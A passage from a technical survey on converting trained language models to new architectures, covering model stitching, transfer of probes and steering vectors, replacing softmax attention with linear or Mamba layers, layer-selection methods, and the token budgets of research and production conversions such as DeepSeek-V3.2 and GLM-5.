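| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

All six combinations work as language models, but none beats the smaller model on its own. Only the one from GPT-2 small to medium comes close.

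The group had more success moving the tools that researchers use to inspect and control models. A sparse autoencoder breaks a hidden vector into a few active features out of many thousands, which makes the vector easier to interpret. Because the stitches are affine, the group could fold them into the autoencoder's weights and get a new autoencoder for the larger model without training. The new autoencoder performed poorly at first, leaving 42% of the variance unexplained on Gemma 9B, compared with 21% for the original on Gemma 2B. But training that started from a transferred autoencoder needed 30% to 50% less compute to explain about 90% of the variance in Pythia 160M. The stitch took about 1% as much compute as training an autoencoder from scratch. These savings require an existing autoencoder for the smaller model, and they disappear for small autoencoders.

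Probes are simple classifiers that read a property, such as the topic of a text, from a model's hidden vectors. A probe trained on Pythia 70M was about as accurate on the larger model's translated vectors as a probe trained directly on the larger model. Probes that used only a few autoencoder features also transferred on most datasets, but the probes for programming code and language identification needed retraining.

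Steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's hidden vectors to change its behaviour, gave the most uneven results. Chen's group used them to make Gemma 9B answer in another language without being asked to. A vector transferred from the 2B model produced German 83% of the time, against 85% for the 9B model's own vector. For Greek, the figures were 4% and 87%. Transfer worked better for languages common in web text. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well.

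Features that respond to sentence structure, such as one that marks the last comma in a list, transferred fairly reliably. Features tied to meaning transferred either well or hardly at all. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models use much of their extra width for increasingly specific meanings, which would have no counterpart in the smaller model. Each pair of models came from one family and shared a tokenizer and training data, so the results cover only a change of size. If the same approach works across architectures, a laboratory migrating to a new one might save part of the cost of rebuilding its probes and other monitoring tools.

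### Joining different architectures

In *NinaXander*, Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) joined a transformer, Pythia, to RWKV, a recurrent model that uses a form of linear attention. Both models have about 7 billion parameters, 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. They also share a tokenizer and were trained on the same large body of text. The group chose this pair partly to make the join easier. The adapter between the models was larger than an affine stitch and included a nonlinear step. It had 268.5 million parameters, 1.9% of the two models' combined total, and was trained on vectors from about 232,000 tokens of Alpaca, an instruction dataset.

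The table compares the original models with two combinations. ARC-Easy and SciQ are sets of science questions on which guessing scores about 25%. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. The WikiText column uses Wikipedia articles, a kind of text the adapter was not trained on.

| Model | KV cache at 4,096 tokens | ARC-Easy | SciQ | WikiText perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
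| Pythia | 2.00 GiB | 65.3% | 81.0% | 16.2 |
| RWKV | none | 61.8% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| 5 Pythia layers, then 27 of RWKV | 0.31 GiB | 62.2% | 69.2% | 45.0 |
| 5 RWKV layers, then 27 of Pythia | 1.69 GiB | 59.6% | 70.9% | 93.9 |

The first combination needs 84% less KV cache than Pythia. RWKV's layers clearly use the translated vectors, since the ARC-Easy score fell to 26.8% when the group instead sent the vectors from Pythia's fifth layer straight to Pythia's output head. But the combination is not significantly more accurate than RWKV alone, which needs no KV cache. It is also far worse at predicting Wikipedia text, partly because the training data was narrow. An affine map fitted on WikiText itself lowered the perplexity from 45.0 to 21.7, which is still almost twice RWKV's.

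Models from different families are harder to join at middle layers when their tokenizers differ. In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) fitted affine maps between independently trained transformers and decoded one model's vectors with another's output head. The maps worked only in the last one or two layers, and text quality across 34 pairs depended strongly on how often the two tokenizers produced the same tokens. Kotama's group could join its models at much earlier layers, perhaps because the models shared a tokenizer and training text.

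*Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) fitted linear maps between the final layers of five models, including Mamba, then checked whether a translated vector was closer to the target model's vector for the same input than to its vectors for 31 other inputs. It was 70% to 97% of the time, where chance is 3%, and the best of the 20 maps linked Mamba to a transformer. Models with different architectures evidently encode some of the same information, but picking one input out of 32 requires much less precision than producing a vector from which another model can continue a text.

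### Why a good stitch does not make migration cheap

Stitching requires two trained models. When researchers find a better architecture, they have only the old model, and the new design has no trained layers to receive its vectors. Kotama and colleagues needed little compute for their adapter because other developers had already pre-trained both Pythia and RWKV. A laboratory moving to a new architecture would first have to train the missing layers, which is most of the work of a migration.

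The stitched model also still runs the old layers, and its skills largely come from them. Gorbett and Jana connected Qwen2.5-7B to the output head of Llama 3 8B. On 100 questions from the MMLU exam, the combination scored 68%, close to Qwen's own 70% and well above Llama's 58%. Connecting Llama to Qwen's output head gave a score of 48%. The first combination still ran all of Qwen's layers and used Llama only for the last step from vector to word, so the experiment did not move Qwen's knowledge into Llama.

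Even as a test of similarity, stitching can mislead, because a flexible map can do some of the computation itself. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that feeding late layers of one small image network into much earlier layers of another still gave high accuracy, although the two should hold quite different information. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, traced the problem to task-loss matching. They stitched layers within a single network, where each layer should be its own best match. Task-loss matching gave that result for 64% of layers in one type of image network and 24% in another, while direct matching gave it for every layer. The maps trained on the task had produced vectors unlike the receiving layers' normal inputs, but these vectors still led to the right answers.

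Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) tested an extreme case of this in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*. They replaced the early layers of an image classifier with clusters of random numbers, one cluster per class, and trained a stitch to connect them to the later layers. From the third block onwards, the classifier assigned at least 97% of the random vectors to the intended class, compared with 76% accuracy on real images. The stitch only had to move each cluster to a place that the classifier associates with some class.

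This objection is weaker against the results of Chen's and Kotama's groups, because both trained their maps on hidden vectors rather than on the final task. When Kotama and colleagues paired the two models' vectors at random, the correspondence vanished. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that matching vectors directly can instead be too strict, because it counts differences that the later layers would ignore. It proposes training the map so that the receiving model's later layers behave as they normally would.

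A laboratory can still use these methods during a migration, most directly in the layer-by-layer matching that many conversions start with. Stitching two models together can also show the depth at which they begin to differ, and it takes very little compute.

### Do capable models converge on the same representations?

Migration might become much easier if all good models ended up with nearly the same internal representations. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed something close to this in 2024 as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises it as the claim that increasingly capable models converge towards a shared statistical representation of the world, despite differences in architecture, training data and type of input. The main evidence was that similarity scores between models rose as the models improved.

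Part of that rise comes from the way researchers measure similarity. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that wider and deeper networks get higher scores regardless of what they have learned. When they corrected each score for the level expected by chance, most of the convergence in overall geometry disappeared. Models still tend to agree on which inputs are close neighbours, but not on how far apart inputs are. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, note that neighbour overlap, the main evidence for the hypothesis, is a much weaker form of agreement than the hypothesis claims.

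Some of the similarity may not come from learning. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which covers language models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, untrained models scored 0.86 on a common similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1, while trained models scored 0.61. The trained models were most similar in the layers that process the input and less similar in those that lead to a decision. If that holds generally, models have least in common in the abilities that a laboratory most wants to keep, such as reasoning.

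Testing compatibility also requires defining what counts as the same representation. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that the hypothesis is neither true nor false until someone specifies which transformations between models are allowed and on which inputs. With few enough inputs, an unrestricted linear map can make any two sets of vectors match, so it is important to test the map on inputs that weren't used to fit it.

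If the strong version of the hypothesis were right, an old model's vectors would be good targets for almost any new architecture. A lab could then train the new layers separately and in parallel, which would save calendar time and probably some compute. But the new layers would still have to learn to produce those vectors, and their small errors would add up, as they did in Raje and colleagues' conversions.

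If two models' representations match only in which inputs are neighbours, migration needs even more training. A layer multiplies the exact vector it receives by its weights, so information about which inputs are similar is not enough to run it. The map or the new layers would have to learn the rest from data that covers everything the model is supposed to do. A laboratory that used too narrow a sample could expect failures like the one Kotama's group saw on Wikipedia text.

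## Replacing attention in a trained model, step by step

Without a second trained model to stitch to, a laboratory that wants to replace attention has to build the new layers inside the old model and use the old layers as their teachers. The procedure has five steps:

1. Decide which layers keep softmax attention.
2. Fill the new linear-attention layers with weights from the old layers.
3. Train each new layer to reproduce the output of the layer it replaces, with everything else frozen.
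4. Train the whole model to reproduce the original's probabilities.
5. Continue training on long texts.

In practice many groups make the first decision after step 3, because they need working replacements to test a choice of layers.

Bick, Li and colleagues set out most of this recipe in *Transformers to SSMs* (2024), when they converted Phi-1.5, a 1.3-billion-parameter transformer, to Mamba-2 layers. *RADLADS* (Goldstein, Alcaide and colleagues, 2025) shortened the recipe and listed many things that had not worked.

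### Why some layers keep softmax attention

A linear-attention layer stores earlier tokens in one matrix, the sum of $v_i k_i^\top$ over all of them. To recall the value stored under key $k_j$, the layer multiplies this matrix by a matching query. Leaving out the function $\phi$, and assuming the query equals $k_j$, the result is

$$S_t k_j = v_j\,(k_j\cdot k_j)+\sum_{i\neq j} v_i\,(k_i\cdot k_j)$$

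The first term is the value the layer is meant to retrieve. The second is interference from every other token, and it disappears only if the other keys are at right angles to $k_j$. Among vectors of 128 numbers, at most 128 can be at right angles to one another, so in a text of thousands of tokens the values mix. Gated DeltaNet's decay and erasure affect which values are kept but don't increase the number that can be stored without interference. Softmax attention avoids the problem because it stores every key and value separately.

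Short tests hardly show this weakness. In *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) converted two 3-billion-parameter models and varied the number of softmax layers. With a single softmax layer, the converted models came close to the originals on common-sense questions, and a model whose attention reached back only 16 tokens also did well on them. But scores on RULER, which tests finding and combining facts in long texts, rose steadily with the number of softmax layers.

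*On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss in Qwen3-1.7B. Replacing all the model's attention lowered its RULER score from 87.7 to 21.9 with Gated DeltaNet and to 9.6 with a simpler gated layer. When Gated DeltaNet replaced only some of the attention layers, the score was 64.5 with softmax attention kept in one layer in seven, 74.5 with one in four, and 80.7 with one in two.

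*Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (Chen, Thai and colleagues, 2026) converted the same model with a method called HALO. The hybrid scored 55.9 on common-sense tests and a purely linear version scored 56.0, so those tests alone give no reason to keep any softmax layers. But when asked to find a planted fact in 32,000 tokens of text, the hybrid succeeded 94% of the time and the purely linear model 2%.

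Another option is to keep softmax attention in every layer but apply it to only some of the tokens. LoLCATs (2024) applies it to the most recent tokens and summarises the rest with linear attention. In *STILL*, Meng, Huo and colleagues (2026) apply it to important tokens as well as recent ones. They measure importance by how much a token's attention to its neighbourhood changes when it cannot attend to itself, and keep the tokens with the largest change. Words such as "not", "never" and "all" were prominent among them. After training on less than 0.4 billion tokens, their model answered every question correctly on a simple retrieval test with 16,000 tokens of text. The number of tokens it can keep is still fixed in advance.

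### Choosing the layers

There are about 1.2 million ways to choose which 7 of 28 layers keep softmax attention, far too many to convert and test. The simplest rule is to space the softmax layers evenly, as designers usually do when they train a hybrid from scratch. But the layers of a trained model have already taken on different roles, and some matter much more for recall than others.

Li and colleagues first converted every layer and trained the result on 700 million tokens. Then, for each layer, they put the original softmax layer back, trained on another 700 million tokens and measured the KL divergence from the original model. They kept softmax attention in the layers where restoring it reduced the divergence most. With a quarter of the layers kept, the converted Qwen2.5-3B scored 86.3 on RULER, compared with 69.0 when the kept layers were evenly spaced. For Llama 3.2 3B, the scores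 were 75.4 and 46.1.

Selecting the layers takes far more training than the final conversion, which needs about 700 million tokens. Multiplying the tokens used to test one layer by 36 layers gives about 25 billion, although Li and colleagues put the figure at 5 to 6 billion. Stopping once the chosen set stopped changing would have saved 58% to 74% of the selection tokens. Ranking the layers by how well their replacements matched them in step 3 would have used even fewer tokens, but it lowered the Qwen model's score to 54.1.

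HALO replaces one attention layer at a time in the original model. It favours keeping the layers whose replacement hurts recall a lot but common-sense answers only a little. This takes 234 million tokens, but like the KL method, it evaluates each layer separately, so it can miss harm that appears only when two layers with the same function are both replaced.

Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models*, therefore score all the layers together. Their method, FlashMorph, runs the softmax layer and its linear replacement side by side and mixes their outputs through a gate $g_\ell$ between 0 and 1:

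$$o_\ell=g_\ell\,o_\ell^{\text{softmax}}+(1-g_\ell)\,o_\ell^{\text{linear}}$$

All gates start at 1. Training changes only the gates, using artificial texts that contain hidden passkeys. It minimises the difference from the original layers' outputs plus a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of the gates, so a gate stays high only where the linear layer is a poor substitute. The layers with the highest gates keep softmax attention. The selection takes 20 million tokens.

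Lan, Wang and colleagues changed FlashMorph because it tests layers under conditions that differ from those in the finished model. Each layer receives the original model's vectors, and the softmax and linear outputs can compensate for each other. FlashMorph2 instead samples complete hybrids, runs each from start to finish and trains their weights along with the layer scores. The table shows RULER scores for Qwen3-1.7B with 7 of its 28 softmax layers kept and the rest replaced by Gated DeltaNet.

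| Selection method | GPU-hours for selection | RULER score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, nothing replaced | 0 | 87.7 |
| Even spacing | 0 | 67.5 |
| HALO | 15 | 68.7 |
| KL-guided | 1,072 | 71.7 |
| FlashMorph | 2 | 73.1 |
| FlashMorph2 | under 4 | 74.5 |

Across two model sizes and three kinds of linear layer, FlashMorph2 scored 8.6 points higher on average than even spacing. The older methods rank less consistently. With a simpler layer called Lightning Attention, the KL-guided choice scored 47.6 on the same model, while even spacing scored 60.4. Each group also reports its own method as the best, so a laboratory should include even spacing in its tests, since choosing evenly spaced layers takes no computation.

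A selection that clusters the softmax layers at the end of the model is a warning sign. When Lan and colleagues removed the start-to-finish runs from FlashMorph2 but kept the weight training, the method selected seven of the last eight layers to keep softmax attention. The first 20 layers were all linear, their errors accumulated, and the score fell to 44.9.

### Filling the new layers with old weights

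The old query, key and value matrices can be reused because linear attention and Mamba perform nearly the same calculation. By Mercer's theorem, linear attention's product $\phi(q)\cdot\phi(k)$ would exactly equal the exponential in softmax attention if the vectors $\phi(q)$ and $\phi(k)$ could be infinitely long. In practice the vectors are finite, so the product only approximates the exponential.

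Mamba-2 updates a state $h_t$ from its input $x_t$ and reads an output $y_t$ from it:

$$h_t=\alpha_t h_{t-1}+B_t x_t^\top,\qquad y_t=h_t^\top C_t$$

The vector $B_t$ determines where the input goes in the state, $C_t$ determines what the layer reads out, and $\alpha_t$ is the decay factor. Substituting the first equation into itself repeatedly gives a sum over all earlier tokens, which can be set beside linear attention:

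$$y_t=\sum_{i\le t}(\alpha_{i+1}\cdots\alpha_t)\,(C_t\cdot B_i)\,x_i,\qquad o_t=\sum_{i\le t}\big(\phi(q_t)\cdot\phi(k_i)\big)\,v_i$$

If every $\alpha$ equals 1, the two sums match term by term, with $C_t=\phi(q_t)$, $B_i=\phi(k_i)$ and $x_i=v_i$. The new layer can therefore reuse the old query, key and value matrices to compute $C$, $B$ and $x$, respectively. Only the decay factors are new, and lowering them below 1 during training sets how quickly the layer discounts earlier inputs.

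Moudgil and colleagues had to adapt Mamba in three ways to use this correspondence. An ordinary Mamba layer has no value matrix before the recurrence, so they added one. They initialized the short convolution and output gate to pass their input through unchanged. They also restored the denominator of softmax attention by appending a 1 to every value vector. The extra entry in the output is then $\sum_i\phi(q_t)\cdot\phi(k_i)$, and the layer divides the other entries by it.

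For $\phi$ they used Hedgehog, an earlier method in which a small neural network learns the function from the old layer's behaviour. Such a network can change the length of the query and key vectors. This matters because the exponential in softmax attention is very sensitive to length. Meng and colleagues keep the direction that the network computes but restore the original length:

$$u=\frac{f(x)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert}\,\lVert x\rVert$$

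where $x$ is the old query or key and $f$ is the network.

Many recent conversions use newer linear layers and copy the old model's matrices into them, without a learned $\phi$. Where the old model shares keys and values between heads, Chen and colleagues give each head its own copy, since a linear layer has no KV cache to shrink. These copies and the added output gates make the converted model about 10% larger.

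Good starting weights for attention help, but they aren't essential. When Goldstein and colleagues started the attention matrices from random values, results were consistently worse but still reasonable. They take this as a sign that most factual knowledge is stored in the feed-forward networks. *Copy the Same, Distill the Difference* (2026) reports a similar pattern in image transformers, where copying the feed-forward weights brought most of the benefit and distillation worked better than copying for attention. A new kind of attention that can't reuse the old matrices may therefore still need little training to adopt. Changing the feed-forward networks would probably require more.

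### Matching each new layer to the old one

In step 3, the original model runs on ordinary text, and each new layer receives the same input as the old layer beside it. Training reduces the squared difference between their outputs:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{match}}=\sum_{\ell}\big\lVert A^{\text{new}}_\ell(h_\ell)-A^{\text{old}}_\ell(h_\ell)\big\rVert^2$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector that reaches layer $\ell$ in the original model. No new layer depends on another's output, so they can all train at the same time.

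Goldstein's group needed 100 million tokens for this step, in pieces of 512 tokens. The step took 45 minutes on eight AMD MI300X chips for a model of 7 billion parameters. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, fell from a high 0.001 to 0.00001, roughly the rate at which the original model's pre-training had ended.

When Goldstein's group skipped the step and went straight to training the whole model, the loss levelled off at a higher value and stayed there even with longer training. Bick and colleagues had started with an extra step, matching the full table of attention weights between all pairs of tokens. Goldstein's group tried something similar, but it neither saved time nor lowered the final loss.

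A matching loss that stays high suggests that the new layer is a poor fit for the old one. The group got disappointing results from RWKV-6, a recurrent design, until it removed two features of how the layer handles decay and the current token. Another problem would not have shown up in a trial on a small model. At around 14 billion parameters and above, normalising the output of the new layers made training unstable, and the group had to scale the keys instead.

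If the new model has a different number of layers from the original, their layers can no longer be matched one to one. Wang and colleagues match layer $\ell$ of a student with $L$ layers to layer $\lfloor \ell T/L\rfloor$ of a teacher with $T$ layers. They tested this mainly on image models.

For some models, matching needs no gradual training. In *ET*, Guo, Lu and colleagues (2026) froze the old weights and calculated the few new ones by least squares, the method used to fit a line to data. They converted an image classifier in 31 seconds on one A100 chip, using 1,024 unlabelled images, and lost 0.19 percentage points of accuracy. But their layers still apply exact softmax attention to as many as 41% of the positions in an image, and they tested only image models.

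### Training the whole model against the original

Step 4 corrects the errors that build up when the new layers feed into one another. Training on ordinary text minimises the KL divergence between the converted model's probabilities and the original's. Goldstein and colleagues used 250 to 700 million tokens, and Chen and colleagues used 1 billion.

Goldstein's group found that freezing the feed-forward networks, which hold much of the knowledge, made the model much worse, probably because the old weights have to adjust to the way the new layers use the hidden vectors. LoRA, a common method that saves memory by training only small additions to the weights, also made the model worse. A laboratory should therefore plan for enough memory to train every weight while also running the original model. The group kept the learning rate at 0.00001 so that the feed-forward networks would change only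 slightly.

Larger batches did not make the model converge faster, because the number of updates mattered more than the number of tokens in each. At 49,000 tokens per update, training on 500 million tokens takes about 10,000 updates. This took 5.5 hours for the 7-billion-parameter model and 54 hours for the 72-billion-parameter model.

The choice of text also matters. Goldstein's group tried several collections and found that DCLM, a filtered set of web pages, worked best with the Qwen models. They suspect that the best choice depends on what the original model was trained on. Often only the developer knows what that was, which gives it an advantage over an outsider converting the same model.

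### Extending the model to long texts

After step 4, Goldstein and colleagues' models had recovered most of their benchmark scores but made poor use of long contexts, because they had trained on pieces of only 512 tokens. The group therefore trained them on another 100 million tokens, in pieces of 16,384. This step uses ordinary next-token prediction without the original model, and dropping that model frees memory for the longer texts. The group later found that it could largely avoid this step by using pieces of 4,096 tokens in step 4 and giving the new layers a learning rate ten times that of the rest of the model.

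Switching to different training text at this stage can cause problems that test scores may not show. With some custom datasets, the group's model used more and more adjectives as it wrote.

In hybrids, how the model represents position becomes important. Transformers usually rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, which often works badly on texts longer than those used in training. Chen and colleagues removed the rotation from the softmax layers and used it in the linear ones. They reasoned that linear layers mostly handle nearby tokens, where order matters most, and softmax layers handle distant ones.

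On texts of 128,000 tokens, the converted Qwen3-1.7B found planted facts 80% of the time, compared with 39% for the original model, even with a standard method for extending the original's range. At 8,000 tokens, the converted model was slightly worse than the original, with 95% against nearly 100%. A conversion that left the rotation in the softmax layers found 20% at 128,000 tokens.

### A worked case: Pythia-1B becomes a Mamba model

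Moudgil and colleagues, mostly at Apple, converted Pythia-1B, a transformer trained on 300 billion tokens, into a model with no softmax attention. Their new layer, HedgeMamba, combines Hedgehog's learned $\phi$ with the Mamba-2 recurrence. In an earlier version of the work, an implementation error kept the decay factors from training properly. The group corrected the error, moved from the first Mamba design to Mamba-2 and reran all the experiments.

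They trained on 10 billion tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They used the first billion for matching, training only the networks that compute $\phi$, and the other 9 billion to train everything except the embeddings and output head. Unlike most groups, they used the actual next token as the target in this second stage, rather than the original model's probabilities. The two stages took 2.8 and 29.8 hours on eight A100 chips, or about 260 GPU-hours in total.

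The converted model reached a perplexity of 14.01, against 13.86 for the original, a difference of only 0.011 in loss. The gap would probably be larger on other text, because the test text came from the same collection the converted model had just trained on.

The loss is larger on benchmarks. On Lambada, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 42.1% to 32.7%. The missing word has already appeared in about 80% of these passages, so exact recall helps. But worse recall doesn't fully explain the loss, because accuracy also fell on HellaSwag, a four-option test of everyday situations, from 47.2% to 42.4%. With the 25% expected from guessing subtracted from both HellaSwag scores, the converted model kept 78% of the original's score, about the same share as on Lambada.

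The starting weights made a large difference. Perplexity stayed above 100 when the group distilled Pythia directly into an ordinary Mamba model, but was 15.74 when they used HedgeMamba without the matching stage. The next table shows the results for different ways of dividing the 10 billion tokens.

| Share of tokens used for matching | Perplexity | Lambada accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15.74 | 25.5% |
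| 10% | 14.01 | 32.7% |
| 25% | 14.16 | 33.1% |
| 50% | 14.47 | 32.7% |
| 75% | 15.08 | 32.1% |
| 90% | 15.99 | 29.7% |
| 100% | 25.71 | 12.1% |

A short matching stage gives most of the benefit, and any further tokens are better used to train the whole model. Adding Mamba's recurrence, convolution and gate matters about as much as how the tokens are split between the two stages. With an even split, adding these components to Hedgehog lowered perplexity from 14.89 to 14.47, mostly because of the gate. Using 10% of the tokens for matching and 90% for training the whole model then lowered it to 14.01. The group's headline comparison with plain Hedgehog combines both changes, because the group ran plain Hedgehog only with the even split.

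Perplexity fell from 16.34 after 1 billion tokens to 15.05 after 3 billion and 14.01 after 10 billion. It was still falling, so more tokens would probably have helped.

Whether the finished model is faster than the original depends on the length of the text. On one A100 chip, with the best batch size for each model, it produced text at 0.66 times the original's speed with 1,000 tokens of context, 1.15 times with 2,000 and 8.5 times with 16,000.

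### How the token budgets changed

Early conversions of language models used a lot of text. SUPRA, a method from 2024, needed 100 billion tokens. The table shows later conversions, including LoLCATs and The Mamba in the Llama as Goldstein and colleagues report them. The 2024 entries are now mainly of historical interest. "None" in the fourth column means the model is purely linear.

| Conversion | Original model | Tokens | Softmax layers kept | Common-sense recovery | Harder test, converted / original |
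|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bick and colleagues, 2024 (MOHAWK) | Phi-1.5, 1.3B | 3 billion | none | 97% | MMLU 24.2 / 41.8 |
| The Mamba in the Llama, 2024 | Llama 3, 8B | 20 billion | 25% | 96% | MMLU 53.7 / 63.9 |
| LoLCATs, 2024, linear version | Llama 3, 8B | 0.04 billion | none | 84% | MMLU 23.8 / 66.6 |
| Goldstein and colleagues, May 2025 (RADLADS) | Qwen2.5, 7B | up to 0.7 billion | none | 100% | MMLU 68.2 / 71.7 |
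| The same | Qwen2.5, 72B | up to 0.7 billion | none | 100% | MMLU 77.5 / 83.4 |
| Chen and colleagues, January 2026 (HALO) | Qwen3, 1.7B | 2.3 billion | 25% | 96% | Planted facts, 32,000 tokens: 94.1 / 99.9 |
| Moudgil and colleagues, April 2026 | Pythia, 1B | 10 billion | none | 95% | Lambada 32.7 / 42.1 |
| Raje and colleagues, September 2026 | Qwen3, 4B | about 3 billion | 25% | 87% | AIME 2024: 52.5 / 73.8 |

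The common-sense column uses the same five tests for every row except those from Chen's and Raje's groups, which chose their own. The differences between most rows are too small to rank the methods. The MMLU results in the last column are more informative. The MOHAWK and linear LoLCATs models scored at the level of guessing (25%) on MMLU, although their common-sense recovery was 97% and 84%, respectively.

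Token budgets fell sharply up to 2025 but have not kept falling. The smallest in the table, LoLCATs' 40 million tokens, is one of the oldest, and it was too small for a purely linear model. With sliding-window softmax attention in every layer, a LoLCATs conversion of Llama 3.1 8B scored 54.9 on MMLU, compared with the original's 66.1. RADLADS then came close to its original model on short tests with 0.7 billion tokens. The hybrids of 2026 use more, partly because their developers also want good results on long texts and hard mathematics.

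Moudgil's group used about 14 times as many tokens as Goldstein's, but over 600 times as large a share of the original model's training tokens (3.3% against less than 0.005%). This is mainly because Moudgil's group converted Pythia, which was trained on only 300 billion tokens, while Goldstein's converted Qwen models, which were trained on many trillions.

Goldstein and colleagues put the cost of converting the 72-billion-parameter model at less than $2,000, but that figure covers one successful run with a tested recipe. They report that each new layer design needs careful testing before it works with the method, so a laboratory that has just invented an architecture would have to pay for those trials as well.

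## What architecture conversion has cost at production scale

Most recent research conversions used about 3 billion tokens or fewer. Companies that convert the models they sell have used far more, up to about a trillion tokens just to repair the converted model. The disclosed conversions used from less than 0.1% to about 6% as many tokens as the original model's training, except in one case where the company trained on new material at the same time.

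### Adding sparse attention to DeepSeek-V3.1

In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek changed only the attention layers of its model V3.1-Terminus. The new layers use sparse attention, in which each token attends to only a selection of the earlier tokens, using ordinary softmax attention. This reduces computation but not memory use, because the model keeps all the keys and values so that it can still retrieve any single token exactly.

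A small added module, the indexer, makes the selection. As DeepSeek-AI (2025) explains in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, it computes a score for each earlier token $s$ from the point of view of the current token $t$:

$$I_{t,s}=\sum_j w_{t,j}\,\max\big(0,\;q^I_{t,j}\cdot k^I_s\big)$$

The indexer has its own queries $q^I$ and keys $k^I$, and the weights $w$ set how much each of its heads counts. The layer then applies softmax attention to the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, or about one in 64 at the end of a 128,000-token text. The indexer still scores every earlier token, so its work grows with the square of the text length, but it has few heads and can run on 8-bit numbers.

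DeepSeek first trained the indexer for 1,000 updates, covering 2.1 billion tokens, with the model frozen and full attention still running. It added up the attention weights of all heads, scaled them to sum to one, and trained the indexer to match the result by minimising the KL divergence. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), which uses a similar warm-up for its own conversions, explains that without this step, poor early selections send the model to uninformative tokens, which harms both the model and the indexer learning from it.

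DeepSeek then turned on token selection and trained all the weights for 15,000 updates on 943.7 billion tokens, in sequences of 128,000 tokens. The indexer was still trained to match the attention weights of the selected tokens, while the rest of the model was trained on ordinary next-token prediction. DeepSeek-V3, which V3.1 is based on, was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the conversion used about 6% as many.

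After the same post-training, the converted model and the original had similar benchmark scores and nearly equal ratings on ChatbotArena, a site where users compare anonymous answers. The converted model scored four points higher on AA-LCR, an outside test of reasoning over long texts.

### The same change with 20 billion tokens

Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University made the same change in GLM-5, released in February 2026, with a forty-seventh as many tokens. The model has 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active for each token, and its base training used 28.5 trillion tokens. The GLM-5 Team's *GLM-5* (2026) reports that the indexer warm-up took 1,000 updates on about 2.8 billion tokens and that training with sparse attention used another 20 billion. The two stages together used 0.08% as many tokens as the base training.

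On four tests with 128,000 tokens of text, the sparse model matched the original's perfect score at finding several planted facts and scored 97.0 on a variant of that test, compared with the original's 95.5. It also scored higher on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test (86.0 versus 79.7), but lower on HotpotQA, where the answer depends on more than one passage (63.0 versus 66.3). The team then fine-tuned both models on the same examples, and the two models tied in training loss and on benchmarks.

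### Why DeepSeek used 47 times as many tokens

Much of what the indexer has to learn is already in the trained model. The GLM-5 team tested this on a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, by training only the indexer. On RULER, a long-text test, the score fell from 93.0 to 90.1 at 32,000 tokens and from 79.2 to 71.4 at 128,000. Training the whole model on another 150 billion tokens brought the score to within 0.4 points of the original at 128,000 tokens and slightly above it at 32,000. An indexer can miss a token that matters, as it evidently did when only the indexer was trained, so *GLM-5* overstates the case when it calls this kind of attention lossless by construction.

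*Joint Subspace Sparse Attention for Efficient Long-Context Decoding* (Song, Kim and Kim, 2026) added sparse attention to DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus without any training. The method scores tokens with shortened queries and keys, which it gets by using a matrix $P$ to project both onto a few shared directions. This changes the usual product $q^\top k$ into $q^\top Pk$ and leaves an error of $q^\top(I-P)k$. A short calculation on sample text finds directions that keep this error small. The table compares this version with the original and with the model that DeepSeek trained on 943.7 billion tokens. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

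| Version of the DeepSeek model | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Original, full attention | 86.7 | 81.6 |
| Sparse attention, no training | 87.5 | 80.3 |
| Sparse attention, DeepSeek's training | 87.5 | 78.5 |

The differences are too small to rank the three. Neither test involves long documents, where selecting the wrong tokens would do the most harm. The untrained version selects tokens only while generating text, whereas DeepSeek's model also uses sparse attention while processing input and during post-training. Even so, the change itself seems unlikely to have needed close to a trillion tokens.

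DeepSeek's tokens had the same mix as the data it had used to extend V3.1 to long texts, so the run also gave the model a lot of extra long-text training. If DeepSeek hoped this would improve the model's long-text skills, the four-point gain on AA-LCR is modest. DeepSeek may have wanted the matching data more because it allows a cleaner comparison between the old attention and the new.

Batch size could explain much of the rest. Each of DeepSeek's updates used 480 texts of 128,000 tokens, or 63 million tokens. Goldstein and colleagues found that the number of updates mattered more in a conversion than the number of tokens in each. Kaplan and colleagues measured efficient batch sizes of up to 2 million tokens. At that size, the same 15,000 updates would have used 30 billion tokens, close to the GLM-5 budget. Kaplan's models were much smaller, and larger ones probably tolerate larger batches,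 so this is a guess at the size of the effect. A company with plenty of chips loses little time by using oversized batches, and DeepSeek had no earlier conversion of this kind from which to judge when to stop.

Neither company published the mid-run scores that would settle the question. The GLM-5 figure is the better guide to what a laboratory would need to make the same change, with some allowance for the drop on HotpotQA.

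### Repairing a mostly linear model

Linear attention is a bigger change, because the converted layers lose exact access to most past tokens. The Ling Team at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, made this change in two models that had each been trained on 20 trillion tokens. *Every Attention Matters* (Han, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting models, which the company released as Ring-linear 2.0. The smaller model has 16 billion parameters and keeps softmax attention in one of every five layers. The larger has 104 billion parameters and keeps it in one of every eight layers.

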